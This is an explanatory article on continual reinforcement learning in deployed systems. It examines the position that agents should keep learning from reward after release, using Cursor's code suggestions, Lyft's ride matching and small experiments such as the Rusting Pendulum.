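# Measurable deployment: when a released reinforcement learning agent should keep learning from its reward

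## What is measurable deployment?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that the designers attach to outcomes. Developers usually train the program before release and then leave it as it is. Some products, however, record how each decision turned out, so the program can still receive reward after release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, called this situation "measurable deployment" if the program could still perform better. They argued that such a program should keep learning for as long as it is in use.

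The code editor Cursor is a convenient example. While a programmer types, a model called Tab predicts the next edit. If the prediction looks likely enough, the editor shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs on every user action, over 400 million requests a day according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post by Jain and two colleagues (2025). This gives Cursor a very large record of which suggestions programmers accepted and which they ignored, which it uses to train the next version of the model.

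The standard terms of reinforcement learning fit this case fairly directly. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, here the Tab model. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including the programmer and the code. The state is the information the agent has when it decides, roughly the current code, and the action is to show a particular suggestion or to show nothing. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. In systems like this one the policy is a trained model, so retraining the model means changing the policy. The reward is positive when the programmer accepts a suggestion, negative when the programmer rejects one, and zero when the agent shows nothing.

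### Grades without answers

An acceptance tells Cursor that a suggestion was good enough to take. It leaves open whether some other suggestion would have been better, and a rejection on its own gives no hint of what the programmer wanted. Sutton and Barto, in the second edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), call this evaluative feedback: it grades the action that the agent took and carries no information about the rest. Instructive feedback gives the correct action whatever the agent did. Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, depends on it, as when a photograph comes with the label "cat". (An editor is a slightly impure case, since it also records what the programmer types after a rejection, and that comes close to a label. The method that Jain describes takes its reward from acceptances and does not use the later typing as a correct answer.)

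An agent gets feedback only on the actions it takes, so if it always takes the one that currently looks best, it may never discover a better one. Sutton and Barto showed this by having several simple agents make 1,000 choices in each of 2,000 randomly generated problems, with ten actions and noisy rewards in each problem. The agent that always chose the action with the highest estimated reward settled at an average reward of about 1 per choice, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first tries of that action had turned out badly and it never went back. An agent that chose at random one time in ten did better in the long run, although it could pick the best action at most 91% of the time, because only a tenth of its random choices would be the best action.

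Exploration means trying actions that do not look best in order to learn their reward. It uses computing time in a simulator, but after release the burden falls on users, some of whom will see a suggestion that the model would not have ranked first.

Cursor's method also needs on-policy data, which is data produced by the version of the policy about to be updated. The method raises the probability of actions that earned high reward and lowers the probability of those that earned low reward, and this calculation is correct only if the recorded actions came from the current policy. Once an update changes the policy, the acceptances already collected are responses to a slightly different model. Jain addresses this by releasing the new version to users quickly and collecting fresh reactions.

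### One step or many

In a contextual bandit problem, the agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, but its action doesn't affect the next situation. In the full reinforcement learning problem, an action also changes what comes next, so a choice with a poor immediate reward can still be the right one.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that interact with people, illustrates the difference with medical examples. A clinical trial that gradually shifts new participants towards the treatment that has worked best so far makes one decision per person, so it is reasonable to treat it as a bandit. This is less reasonable for a phone app that repeatedly decides whether to prompt the same person to take a walk, because badly delivered prompts today can lead that person to delete the app, leaving no further decisions to make.

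For problems of the second kind an agent commonly relies on a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a given state. In the usual notation the quantity it estimates is

V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | S₁ = s],

where E is the average over everything that might happen under the current policy, R₁ is the next reward, and γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts, which is the bandit's objective. With γ at 0.9 the agent looks about ten steps ahead, since the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ).

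Ride-hailing needs this longer view. When Lyft assigns a driver to a rider, where the trip ends affects which riders the driver can serve next. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) therefore value a trip at its fare plus the value of its end location minus the value of its start location, adjusted for the trip's length and the chance of cancellation. Cursor's basic calculation treats each suggestion as a one-step problem. This is an approximation, because an accepted suggestion changes the code that the next one has to fit. Jain mentions that the reward in actual use makes some allowance for follow-on suggestions elsewhere in the code.

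### The two conditions

Behdin and colleagues define a deployment as measurable when the agent both lacks the capacity or resources to be optimal and still receives evaluative feedback, as a reward, after release.

An agent can fall short of the best policy in two ways. Its model may be unable to express that policy, because the model is finite and the world is far more complicated. Or the model may be able to express it, but finding it would take more time, computation or data than is practical. Agents in most commercial products probably fall short of the best policy (no one has an optimal policy for suggesting code, for example), so in practice whether a deployment is measurable depends mostly on whether the reward is available.

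Checkers is the standard example of a game where an agent can avoid the limitation. It has about 500 billion billion possible positions, yet IEEE Spectrum (2007) reported that the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues had proved that perfect play always ends in a draw. A large number of positions does not by itself make the best policy impossible to find. Behdin and colleagues say that further learning would not improve the win rate of Schaeffer's program, and the program does have nothing left to learn if the aim is never to lose.

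The claim is a little too strong if it is about wins. Sutton and Barto give the example of a noughts and crosses player that assumes a perfect opponent. It avoids any position from which it could lose, even if its actual opponent always blunders there. A checkers program could presumably win more games against weak players by learning their particular mistakes. Whether an agent is already optimal depends on what its designers want from it, so someone has to settle that before applying the definition.

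A robot vacuum cleaner can fail the other condition. Engineers can surround a Roomba in a factory with instruments that score every run, but in a home nobody scores the runs and feedback is sporadic at best. The machine and its policy may be identical in both places, so whether a deployment is measurable depends on where and how people use the agent. A company can sometimes make a deployment measurable by adding sensors or asking customers for feedback.

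Behdin and colleagues later qualify their position when they answer the objection that rewards may be sparse, delayed or missing. They say it covers cases where the signal exists and "can be trusted". This is in effect a third condition, and it is much harder to check than the other two. Meeting the definition does not by itself show that an agent should keep learning. For that, they need the further argument that an agent which cannot reach the best policy always has something to gain from adapting.

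### How often the policy changes

Developers most commonly train a policy, release it and freeze it, a practice Behdin and colleagues call train-then-fix. This can be sensible. Gazi and colleagues cite the agent that beat champion human players at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. Its developers trained it in simulation and then raced it as a fixed policy. They had an accurate simulator, and although opponents varied, the cars, the controls and the aim of the race did not change much between races.

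When conditions change, developers often retrain periodically, replacing the frozen policy with one trained on newer data. In a conceptual sketch by Behdin and colleagues, which is not based on measurements, performance decays until it falls below a level people have chosen and they retrain the policy. Performance then jumps back up and starts to decay again. A continual learner, by contrast, never stops updating its policy from experience.

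Deployed systems fall along a scale between these practices. Cursor appears on it twice because the company applies a similar method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes that method. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model that a company can test and release.

| System | How often the policy changes | Practice | Described by |
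|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo racing agent | Never after release | Train-then-fix | Gazi and colleagues |
| Most language models, as of 2025 | Every few months, with a new release | Periodic retraining | Jain |
| Ride-matching systems before Lyft's | After an extended period, for instance a week | Periodic retraining | Azagirre and colleagues |
| Cursor's Composer | A new checkpoint as often as every five hours | Continual learning | Jackson and colleagues |
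| Cursor's Tab | A new checkpoint every 1.5 to 2 hours | Continual learning | Jain |
| Lyft's matching system | Every few seconds | Continual learning | Azagirre and colleagues |

The last two practices are less distinct than they look in the table. Behdin and colleagues grant that periodic retraining is also a way of learning from experience. In their account, the difference is that people decide when to retrain, after noticing a decline, whereas a continual learner decides for itself when to update. Composer is hard to classify by that test. Its checkpoints arrive several times a day, but Cursor tests each one and releases it only if the results are good, so the agent does not control its own updates. A system that a company retrained every night on an automatic trigger would qualify as a continual learner about as well as Composer does.

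The word "online" does not help much here because it covers very different update speeds. Jain applies it to a loop that takes up to two hours, and Azagirre and colleagues to one that takes seconds, while Jackson and colleagues call their five-hour cycle "real-time". In each case, the system learns from its own decisions while people are using it. But between two checkpoints of Tab, every user deals with the same frozen model, and there is time to examine the next one before it goes out. At Lyft, the estimates behind a match can change between one request and another made a few seconds later.

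### Rewards that stand in for something else

These systems measure what people want from them only indirectly. Programmers want working code and less effort, and riders want to arrive soon without paying too much. The companies record acceptances and fares, as a video feed records clicks and viewing time, because software can record them easily and at scale. A proxy reward is a quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about.

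The gap between the two can arise at the moment of recording. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the software project RLinf, describes an editor plug-in that reports a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab, and as not accepted when the user makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass. If a programmer likes a long suggestion but spends eleven seconds reading it, the plug-in reports it as not accepted. The ten-second limit is a convention, and a team that chose thirty seconds would train its model on a different reward.

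Even a correctly recorded acceptance can mislead, because people may delete the code a minute later or find a bug in it the next month. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues report how often the agent's edits persist in the codebase and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up message. These measures are closer to what programmers care about, though code can also persist because nobody has looked at it again. Lyft's reward is the driver's earnings in dollars, with no separate term for rider satisfaction, so Azagirre and colleagues had to look at cancellations and star ratings in their experiments to learn whether riders gained as well.

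This matters for the condition that the signal can be trusted. Behdin and colleagues list click-through rates, revenue and suggestion acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback that companies already have and fail to use. These measurements are usually accurate, but we can't tell from even a perfectly accurate count of clicks whether more clicks leave people better off. Jackson and colleagues write that if their reward truly captures what users want, then a model that scores higher on it is by definition a better model. The definition of measurable deployment does not guarantee that a reward captures what users want.

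## Why might the best deployed agent never stop learning?

The argument starts from a definition. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a reinforcement learning problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. They contrast this with the usual view of a game like Go, where an agent that has mastered the game can stop. Behdin and colleagues argue that measurable deployments are continual problems, roughly as follows:

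1. A problem is continual if its best agents never stop learning.
2. In a measurable deployment the agent cannot reach the best policy, because its model or its resources are too limited.
3. The world also keeps changing after release, through the agent's own actions, outside events, new goals and situations that training did not cover.
4. So whichever policy the agent settles on, it would earn more reward by continuing to adapt.
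5. The agent still receives a reward after release, which it can use to adapt.
6. The best agents therefore never stop learning, and the deployment is a continual problem.

They conclude that designers should build agents that never settle on a policy. This conclusion depends mostly on the fourth claim, which is harder to establish than it looks. To judge that claim, we need to know what "stop learning" and "best agent" mean here.

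### What counts as stopping

The policy set Π contains every policy that the agent's model can express. For a neural network, each setting of the weights is one policy. The learning rule is a function σ that picks a policy from Π after each new piece of experience. For a network, this function is the training algorithm. If h is everything that has happened so far, σ(h) is the policy the agent uses next.

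An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves like one fixed member of the policy set whatever happens next. Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 64 adjustable numbers. The training algorithm's step size controls how far each new experience moves those numbers. If the algorithm shrinks the step size to zero, the network ends up with one final setting and the agent has stopped learning, but if the algorithm keeps adjusting the step size and it never reaches zero, the agent never settles. Abel and colleagues apply the definition strictly, so an agent does not qualify as a continual learner if it would settle for good after even one possible course of events.

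The best agents are those with the highest performance among the agents available to the designer:

Λ* = arg max v(λ, e), taken over all λ in Λ,

where Λ is the set of available agents, e is the environment, and v is a measure of future reward, such as the average reward per step in the long run. The problem is continual if every agent in Λ* keeps switching between policies forever. It follows that no fixed policy can be among the best agents.

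Whether a problem counts as continual depends on what the designer puts in the policy set. Abel and colleagues proved that, apart from a special case, any continual problem stops being continual under some other choice of policy set. This is possible because a policy and a complete learning program are both, mathematically, functions from past experience to actions. If the designer puts the whole program in the set, including its update procedure, the agent uses that one item forever and counts as having stopped learning.

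A language model with frozen weights can still adapt to what a user told it earlier in a conversation. This model has stopped learning if a policy is a setting of the weights, but it keeps changing its policy if a policy is a rule for answering the latest message alone. Behdin and colleagues accept that adaptation within a conversation could in principle count as continual learning.

Abel and colleagues reply that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because engineers work with a particular type of network and a limited budget for memory and computation. That seems right for comparing designs. But it also means the definition alone does not require anyone to update a model's weights after release, since an agent could meet it with fixed weights and a good memory.

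### Histories that never repeat

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the environment's next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. These probabilities never change, so an optimal policy exists, and an agent that finds it has nothing left to learn. Behdin and colleagues object that defining the problem this way already implies that learning will end. They add that a deployed agent usually can't reset the world or return to an earlier state, and that real environments rarely stay the same.

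They replace states with histories, as Abel and colleagues do. A history is the full sequence of actions and observations,

h = a₀o₁a₁o₂ … aₜ₋₁oₜ,

and the environment is a function e(h, a) that gives the probability of each possible next observation. Each action makes the history longer, so no history ever occurs twice. If a video service recommends the same film to someone on Monday and on Tuesday, the second recommendation goes to a person who has already seen the first. An agent can't store the whole history, so it works from a compressed summary of it.

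Dropping the Markov assumption is more realistic, but many proofs that standard algorithms converge depend on it. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees no longer hold without the assumption, and they ask researchers to find out which weaker guarantees still hold.

The history model allows for endless change but gives no reason to expect it. For example, someone who bets on a biased coin has a history that never repeats, but the best bet is the same every time. Markov decision processes are also a special case of the history model. To show that an agent should keep learning, we need a claim about the world it operates in.

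### A world too large for the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) propose in their Big World Hypothesis that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should instead keep updating an approximate one. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the same situation as a small agent in a big world. The agent cannot store everything, so it has to select what it takes in and keeps.

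Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, argue formally that larger models won't eventually catch up with the world. They model the agent as a program running inside a larger computation that also contains everything else, so an agent of any size is smaller than its world. They also show that the agent does worse if it stops learning, but this result uses a special objective they call interactivity. An agent scores well on it if its behaviour keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from its past experience, which requires it to keep finding new things to learn. The result doesn't automatically apply to a ride-matching agent, because earning a reward in dollars doesn't require this. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind in modern AI, also struggled to sustain interactivity.

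There is also a rival hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the Big World Hypothesis against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. On that view, models trained on enough varied data converge on the same underlying picture of reality. An agent trained in a good enough simulation might then work in the real world without learning anything further. Neither hypothesis is established. (Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in theirs, since according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* they have co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build continually learning agents.)

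For a given product, I expect the size of the world to matter less than how much of it affects the reward. A checkers program runs in the same enormous world as a code editor, but almost none of that world can change the result of a game.

### Four ways the world changes

Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after release.

The agent's own actions can change its environment. A recommender that keeps suggesting a certain kind of video can change what its users like, and Lyft's matches change where its drivers are.

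**Outside changes.** Demand for rides varies with the season, robot joints wear out, and programmers adopt new libraries.

**Changing goals.** A company may start to care more about long-term subscriptions than about clicks, or a regulator may introduce a new safety rule.

A deployed agent can face situations it never met in training. Cursor's Tab model, for example, handles so many requests that some involve code unlike anything in its training data. Behdin and colleagues include "black swans" among these situations, which are rare and very harmful events that an agent may treat as impossible.

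They also judge that the most important source is new situations for Cursor, the agent's own actions for Lyft, and outside changes for robots trained in simulation and then used in the real world. These are their own assessments, not measurements.

Further learning helps with changes that the policy cannot observe, or that its training did not prepare it for. A fixed policy can handle the daily rise and fall in demand if it takes the time of day as an input, and the movement of drivers around the city if it observes where they are. Lyft's method already includes the value of a trip's end location.

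If a company changes its goals but not the reward, an agent that keeps learning will get better at pursuing the old goals. Somebody has to change the reward before the agent can adapt, so people remain involved however often the policy changes. A situation can also be new to the agent even though the environment hasn't changed. For example, the training data may not include an event with a constant one-in-a-million chance. If that event is catastrophic, the agent may learn from it too late.

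### Evidence from small experiments

Abel and colleagues tested a simple case in a grid world with ten versions, which differ in their walls and rewards. The agent can't see which version is active, and at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch. They compared two forms of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation. One kept its step size at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero. The agent with the constant step size kept learning and earned more reward, averaged over 250 runs.

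Abel and colleagues call this conclusion unsurprising, since they gave each version its own unique best policy and no fixed policy could do well in all ten. The comparison would have been more informative with a third agent that stored ten good policies and used its recent experience to choose among them. It would presumably have beaten the other two. It would also count as never having stopped learning, because it would keep switching policies even after it had nothing new to find out.

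Continued learning can help even in a world that doesn't change. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) distinguished converging, where the agent settles on the best single solution, from tracking, where it keeps adjusting to recent experience. They gave a simple example of an unchanging problem where tracking performs better than any converging algorithm.

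The master's thesis *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes an example of this kind. An agent wanders at random among twenty positions, ten black and ten white. It occasionally looks at the colour of its current position, and it has to predict what it would see. It can store what it has learned in only one adjustable number. The best fixed prediction is a 50% chance of black, which gives an average loss of 0.69 (lower is better).

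A tracking agent, which shifts its prediction strongly towards the latest colour, did much better. With the best step size Koop tried, the agent's loss was 0.10 when it looked on 80% of steps, 0.24 when it looked on half of them, and 0.45 when it looked on 20%. Very large step sizes did worse than the fixed prediction, because they made the prediction so extreme that it took many observations to reverse after the agent crossed into the other colour.

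Tracking works here because neighbouring positions usually have the same colour, so the last colour the agent saw is a good predictor of the next. In effect, the agent uses its one number as a memory of where it is. If we gave it a separate memory of the last colour it saw, a fixed rule using that memory could get much of the same benefit. The experiment is good evidence that an agent with limited capacity should use its recent experience, and updating the policy is one way to do so.

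Koop reports a larger test on Go, played on a five-by-five board. The converging agent learned general weights from 250,000 practice games before each match. The tracking agent began each match untrained, and before every move it played 10,000 practice games against itself from the current position. The tracking agent won 62.5% of the matches when both agents could recognise only single points on the board, and 86.5% when they could recognise patterns of up to three by three. It also used less than half as much computing time as the converging agent.

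Both Go agents knew the rules, so the tracking agent could simulate any number of games. A code editor can't similarly simulate a programmer's reaction thousands of times before it shows a suggestion. On a larger board, Silver tested three agents against GnuGo, an open-source program, at its weakest level. An agent with only general weights won 5% of games, one with only weights learned during play won 18%, and one with both won 32%. These results suggest keeping a stable base policy and adapting on top of it, rather than constantly changing the whole policy.

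### The Rusting Pendulum

Behdin and colleagues' own experiment uses a simulated pendulum, a rod with a hinge at one end. The agent must apply torque, a turning force, to swing the rod upright and hold it there. The reward is negative at every step and gets closer to zero as the rod becomes more upright and steady. In the Rusting Pendulum, friction at the hinge grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed, plus some noise, so torques that once raised the rod become too weak. The agent observes the rod's position and speed, but not the friction.

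The continual learner used Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that updates its value estimates at each step, and ran for a single episode of 250,000 steps with no resets. For the frozen arm of the experiment, Behdin and colleagues saved a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without updates. Each frozen policy therefore reflected only what the continual learner had learned by the time the copy was saved, with no separate or broader training.

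On an ordinary pendulum, where friction does not grow, the frozen policy matched the learner once the learner had converged. On the rusting pendulum, the frozen policy got worse as friction rose beyond the levels in its training, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 independent runs. Behdin and colleagues say that tuning the learning rate for each problem might reduce the gap.

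The toy experiment covers only one of the four sources of change, a gradual outside change in one direction. Its reward is exact and arrives at every step, and a fall harms nobody. It also lacks a strong fixed competitor. Behdin and colleagues could have trained a fixed policy in advance on many levels of friction, or given one a memory of recent movements from which it might infer how stiff the hinge had become. The experiment has no arm that retrains once performance falls below a threshold, which is the practice they most want to replace.

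### Does the conclusion follow?

An agent can be unable to reach the best policy and still have no reason to keep learning. Suppose a pricing agent can charge only £1 or £2 for a drink, the ideal price is £1.60, and demand never changes. The agent does best by finding out which price earns more and then charging that price forever. Further learning gains nothing, and each time the agent tries the other price to check, it earns a little less.

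The argument requires that different policies in the agent's set do best at different times, and that the reward reveal which one to use soon enough for the agent to benefit. Koop's wandering agent and the Rusting Pendulum meet both conditions. Behdin and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in most real deployments, no available policy does best across everything the agent might encounter. They support it with the four sources of change, the pendulum, and the gains that Cursor and Lyft reported, but they do not measure how quickly the best available policy changes in any particular deployment.

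A shortage of time or data is an even weaker reason for an agent never to stop learning. If an agent could find an optimal policy after two more years of experience, and the world stayed the same, it should learn for two more years and then stop. Updates can also make a policy worse, even when a better one exists. The reward may be too noisy to show which changes would improve the policy, and neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new data (loss of plasticity).

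The definition also leaves out the cost of learning. Abel and colleagues measure performance by reward alone, so computing, testing and staff time count only if the designer includes them in the reward. If they are left out, an agent that earns an extra penny a year through constant updates counts as better than a frozen one, even if the updates cost thousands of pounds. Whether the updates are worth their cost depends on how fast the environment changes.

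The comparison can leave out risk in the same way. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the performance measure as risk-neutral. Under such a measure, an agent whose updates usually help but occasionally cause a disaster can rank above a steadier one with a slightly lower average. Behdin and colleagues point out that average reward can be misleading where failures are irreversible, and they recommend that researchers consider other measures.

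Whether an agent has stopped learning also depends on how much change counts. Abel and colleagues mention a looser version of their definition, in which an agent has stopped once its behaviour is sufficiently similar to a fixed policy. Behdin and colleagues say in a footnote that this version matters in practice, because real deployments have a range of acceptable performance. If Tab's updates altered one suggestion in ten thousand, it might count as having stopped under this version. A team that wanted to freeze such a model and a team that wanted to keep updating it would have little to disagree about.

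Finally, Abel and colleagues assume that a reward function captures everything the agent is for. Behdin and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on their restriction to a signal that "exists and can be trusted". For an agent that learns from clicks, the argument could show at most that the agent that gets the most clicks never stops learning.

### Could offline training or retraining be enough?

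Behdin and colleagues argue that good training before release does not make later learning unnecessary, because no finite training phase can cover everything that happens over a long deployment. They accept that methods such as domain randomisation give the agent a better starting point. In domain randomisation, robotics engineers vary friction, lighting and other conditions in simulation so that the finished policy can cope with many of them. Behdin and colleagues also cite work that cut the samples needed to learn real-world grasping from 580,000 to 5,000, and note that robots trained this way still stop learning after release.

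Behdin and colleagues are right that training has limits, but we also need to know how often an agent meets situations its training didn't cover. They argue that even an industrial arm repeating one task becomes less accurate as its joints wear. If engineers can predict the range of wear, however, they may be able to train the arm for all of it in advance. Preparing a code model for a library that nobody has written yet is much harder. The model might still cope by reading the library's documentation while it works, without any change to its weights. Behdin and colleagues say it is an open question whether such adaptation is enough, particularly for exploration and for working out which earlier action led to a reward.

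Another objection is that companies already adapt their agents by retraining them. Behdin and colleagues grant this, but they argue that letting people decide when and what to update limits the agent to what people know. They think this limit matters most where people know little, as in exploring other planets, or where performance has no ceiling, as in stock trading.

I don't think the definition supports this preference. A policy that engineers replace every month, indefinitely, never settles either, if we count the engineers as part of the learning rule. If the argument succeeds, it shows that the policy should keep changing, but not that an algorithm should decide when, or that two hours is a better interval than a month. To conclude either, a company would need evidence that its people retrain too late or choose the wrong updates.

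Behdin and colleagues come close to saying this in their advice to practitioners, which is more cautious than their title. They say that before investing in continual learning, a team should ask whether its system receives ongoing feedback, whether performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three answers are yes, they say, the team is giving up performance by fixing its policy. Only the first question comes from the definition of measurable deployment. The other two depend on how the product behaves, and a team could begin to answer them by running a frozen copy of its policy for a small share of users and measuring how far it falls behind.

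## How does an agent learn from completed rides?

Lyft began to redesign its matching algorithm in early 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced demand for rides. Riders and drivers came back over the next two years, but at different speeds in different places, and new variants, stimulus payments and jumps in petrol prices kept disturbing the market. Azagirre and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would adapt to such shocks and still work well when drivers were scarce. Lyft launched it in all its markets in late 2021. (Han, Lee and Martin (2022), in *Real-Time Rideshare Driver Supply Values Using Online Reinforcement Learning*, give a more technical account.)

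Every few seconds, the system scores the possible matches between waiting riders and free drivers, picks the best set, and uses the results to adjust the scores for the next round.

### Choosing a set of matches

The obvious rule of sending each rider the nearest free driver works badly when few drivers are free, because the nearest one may be far away. Drivers then spend more of their time driving to pickups and serve fewer riders, which leaves even fewer of them free.

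Lyft instead collects requests for a few seconds and matches them together. Azagirre and colleagues give a stylised example. Rider 1 is three minutes from driver A and two minutes from driver B. A minute later, rider 2 appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If B has already gone to rider 1, A has to drive ten minutes to rider 2, and the two pickups take twelve minutes in total. If the company waits to match both requests together, it can send A to rider 1 and B to rider 2, which reduces the total to eight minutes.

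For each batch, every feasible pair of a rider and a driver gets a weight, a number for how good that match would be. The program then finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight, with no rider or driver in more than one pair. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from the 1950s, can solve this problem exactly. Reinforcement learning is used only to set the weights, which Lyft's engineers previously had to choose themselves.

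### What a match is worth

Lyft's value function V(s) estimates how much an average driver in state s will earn over the following hours. The state includes the driver's location, the time, and nearby supply and demand. Suppose two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 am, and one earns $300 before logging off while the other earns $150. Based on these two drivers, the estimated value of Oakland at 7 am is their average, $225.

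The weight of a match is

w = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the expected fare, p is the chance of a cancellation, s is the driver's present state, s′ is the state at the destination, d is the length of the trip and γ is the discount factor. Roughly, it is the fare plus the change in the driver's prospects.

This example leaves out discounting and cancellations. A rider wants a $45 trip to a place worth $200. A driver whose present place is worth $225 would gain 45 + 200 − 225 = $20 from the match. A second driver, whose place is worth $190, would gain $55. The second driver gets the ride because that match has the higher weight, and the first driver stays in a place worth more than the destination.

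This preference matters only if one of the two drivers stays free. Suppose a second rider wants a $30 trip to a place worth $240:

| | Rider 1: $45 to a place worth $200 | Rider 2: $30 to a place worth $240 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver at a place worth $225 | $20 | $45 |
| Driver at a place worth $190 | $55 | $80 |

Both ways of pairing them add up to $100. In this simplified version, the values determine which riders and drivers go unmatched, but not who is paired with whom. In the full formula, the chance of a cancellation can differ between pairs, for instance because one driver is further away, and this can break the tie.

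A match can also have a negative weight. A $10 trip to a place worth $150 would leave the second driver $30 worse off even after the fare, so the total is higher if the rider waits. The formula therefore puts riders at a disadvantage if they are going somewhere quiet. Lyft's real system has many features that the formula leaves out, and it may well treat these riders better. But a company that uses a formula like this one should check how long they wait.

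### Updating the values

One way to estimate V would be to follow many drivers until they log off and average their earnings, as in the Oakland example. That takes hours, and the market may have changed by then. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using the current estimate for the destination in place of the earnings that are still to come. For each matched driver, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)],

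where the arrow means "replace the old value with" and α is the learning rate, or step size. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what this match suggests the place is worth and the previous estimate.

If the system matches the first driver in the example, the trip is evidence that the driver's starting place is worth 45 + 200 = $245, which is $20 more than the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to $245, from $225 to $227. In the next batch, the same trip would have a weight of only $18 for another driver in that place. The policy has changed slightly, although nobody has retrained a model or released a new version.

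The update uses one estimate to correct another, so if the destination's $200 is wrong, part of the error passes into the new $227. Later trips from the destination correct its value, and those corrections then reach the values of places where trips to it begin. Older estimates also lose influence with each update. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, an estimate keeps about 35% of its original influence after ten updates and about 12% after twenty.

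The system also learns from drivers without a passenger. It treats every four seconds of waiting as a trip with no fare, which slightly lowers the value of that place because of discounting. An area full of idle drivers therefore loses value even if nobody there requests a ride.

Many combinations of place and time have too few trips to estimate their value reliably. Lyft therefore builds each value from shared components for map squares, times of day and vehicle types, giving more weight to squares close to the driver. As a result, a fare in one street also changes the estimates for nearby streets. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep neural networks but judged them too opaque for such an important part of the business.

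The estimates respond to unusual events. In Miami, driver values in the week of New Year's Eve started close to those of the week before. They rose above the earlier week's values on New Year's Eve, when demand increased and there were too few drivers, and were close to them again during the last two days of the week.

### Fares and completions

Lyft's reward is the driver's earnings rather than a point for each completed ride, so a $45 trip to the airport counts five times as much as a $9 trip across town. This suits a company that wants to raise drivers' earnings, but it makes the reward depend on the company's own pricing, so a temporary promotion changes what the agent learns about a place even if nothing there has changed.

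*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi dealt with this problem. The system replaces each fare with a running average of recent prices for trips from the same area. This removes much of the noise, but presumably also slows the response to price changes caused by real changes in demand.

DiDi's infrastructure also could not send the outcome of every order back to the learning system quickly enough, so the system updates its values when it proposes a match, using a predicted probability that the ride will be completed. A separate model trained on past data predicts this probability. If it is 80% in the earlier example, the expected gain is $16 instead of $20, and the estimate moves to $226.60.

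Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues also designed a component that would use actual completion rates across a city to learn how readily to propose risky matches. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it did not go into large-scale use because the production system had no simple way to look up those rates in real time. So the agent learned continually, but mostly from forecasts of completed rides. Behdin and colleagues' definition requires a reward signal after release. DiDi had records of completed trips, but they did not arrive in time to be useful to an agent that updates every ten seconds.

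### Testing a policy on a whole city

Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, in which they give the change to a random half of their users and compare the two halves. This assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other, which is false for riders in a city because they share the same drivers.

If Lyft used the new algorithm for half its riders and it moved more drivers to a busy district, riders in the other half would find more drivers there too. Both groups would improve, so comparing them would understate the benefit. The comparison would overstate the benefit if the new algorithm took the best-placed drivers for its own riders, because the other group would then do worse than it would have without the test. Statisticians call these effects of one group on the other interference.

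Lyft used a switchback experiment instead, turning the new algorithm on and off for a whole region at a time. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate the design with one-hour periods. A random draw decides which algorithm runs in the first hour, and the other runs in the second. Each later pair of hours that week gets a new draw. The second week reverses every assignment, so over the two weeks each algorithm runs once in each hourly slot, such as Monday at 8 am. Simple alternation would run the same algorithm at 8 am every day, because a day has an even number of hours.

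Switching creates another kind of interference, because drivers are still where the previous algorithm left them. The new algorithm can move drivers to a district only by giving them passengers going there. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Lyft discarded the data from just before and just after each switch. To measure the settled effect, it also needed periods of more than four hours, which was unusually long for the company. A week contains 168 one-hour periods but only 42 four-hour ones, so the experiment had to run longer to give a reliable answer. It lasted about a month and covered all of Lyft's regions.

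With the new algorithm, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, and the share that riders cancelled fell by 3%. The share of completed rides rated five stars rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the additional revenue at over $30 million a year.

The 13% is a relative reduction in unserved requests, which were probably uncommon, so the absolute change may be small. If 5 in 100 requests went unserved before, for example, about 4.35 would afterwards. Azagirre and colleagues list the changes without the original rates or margins of error, so the published results do not show how many more rides this meant per hundred requests. The results also do not show whether people travelling to quiet areas gained as much as everyone else.

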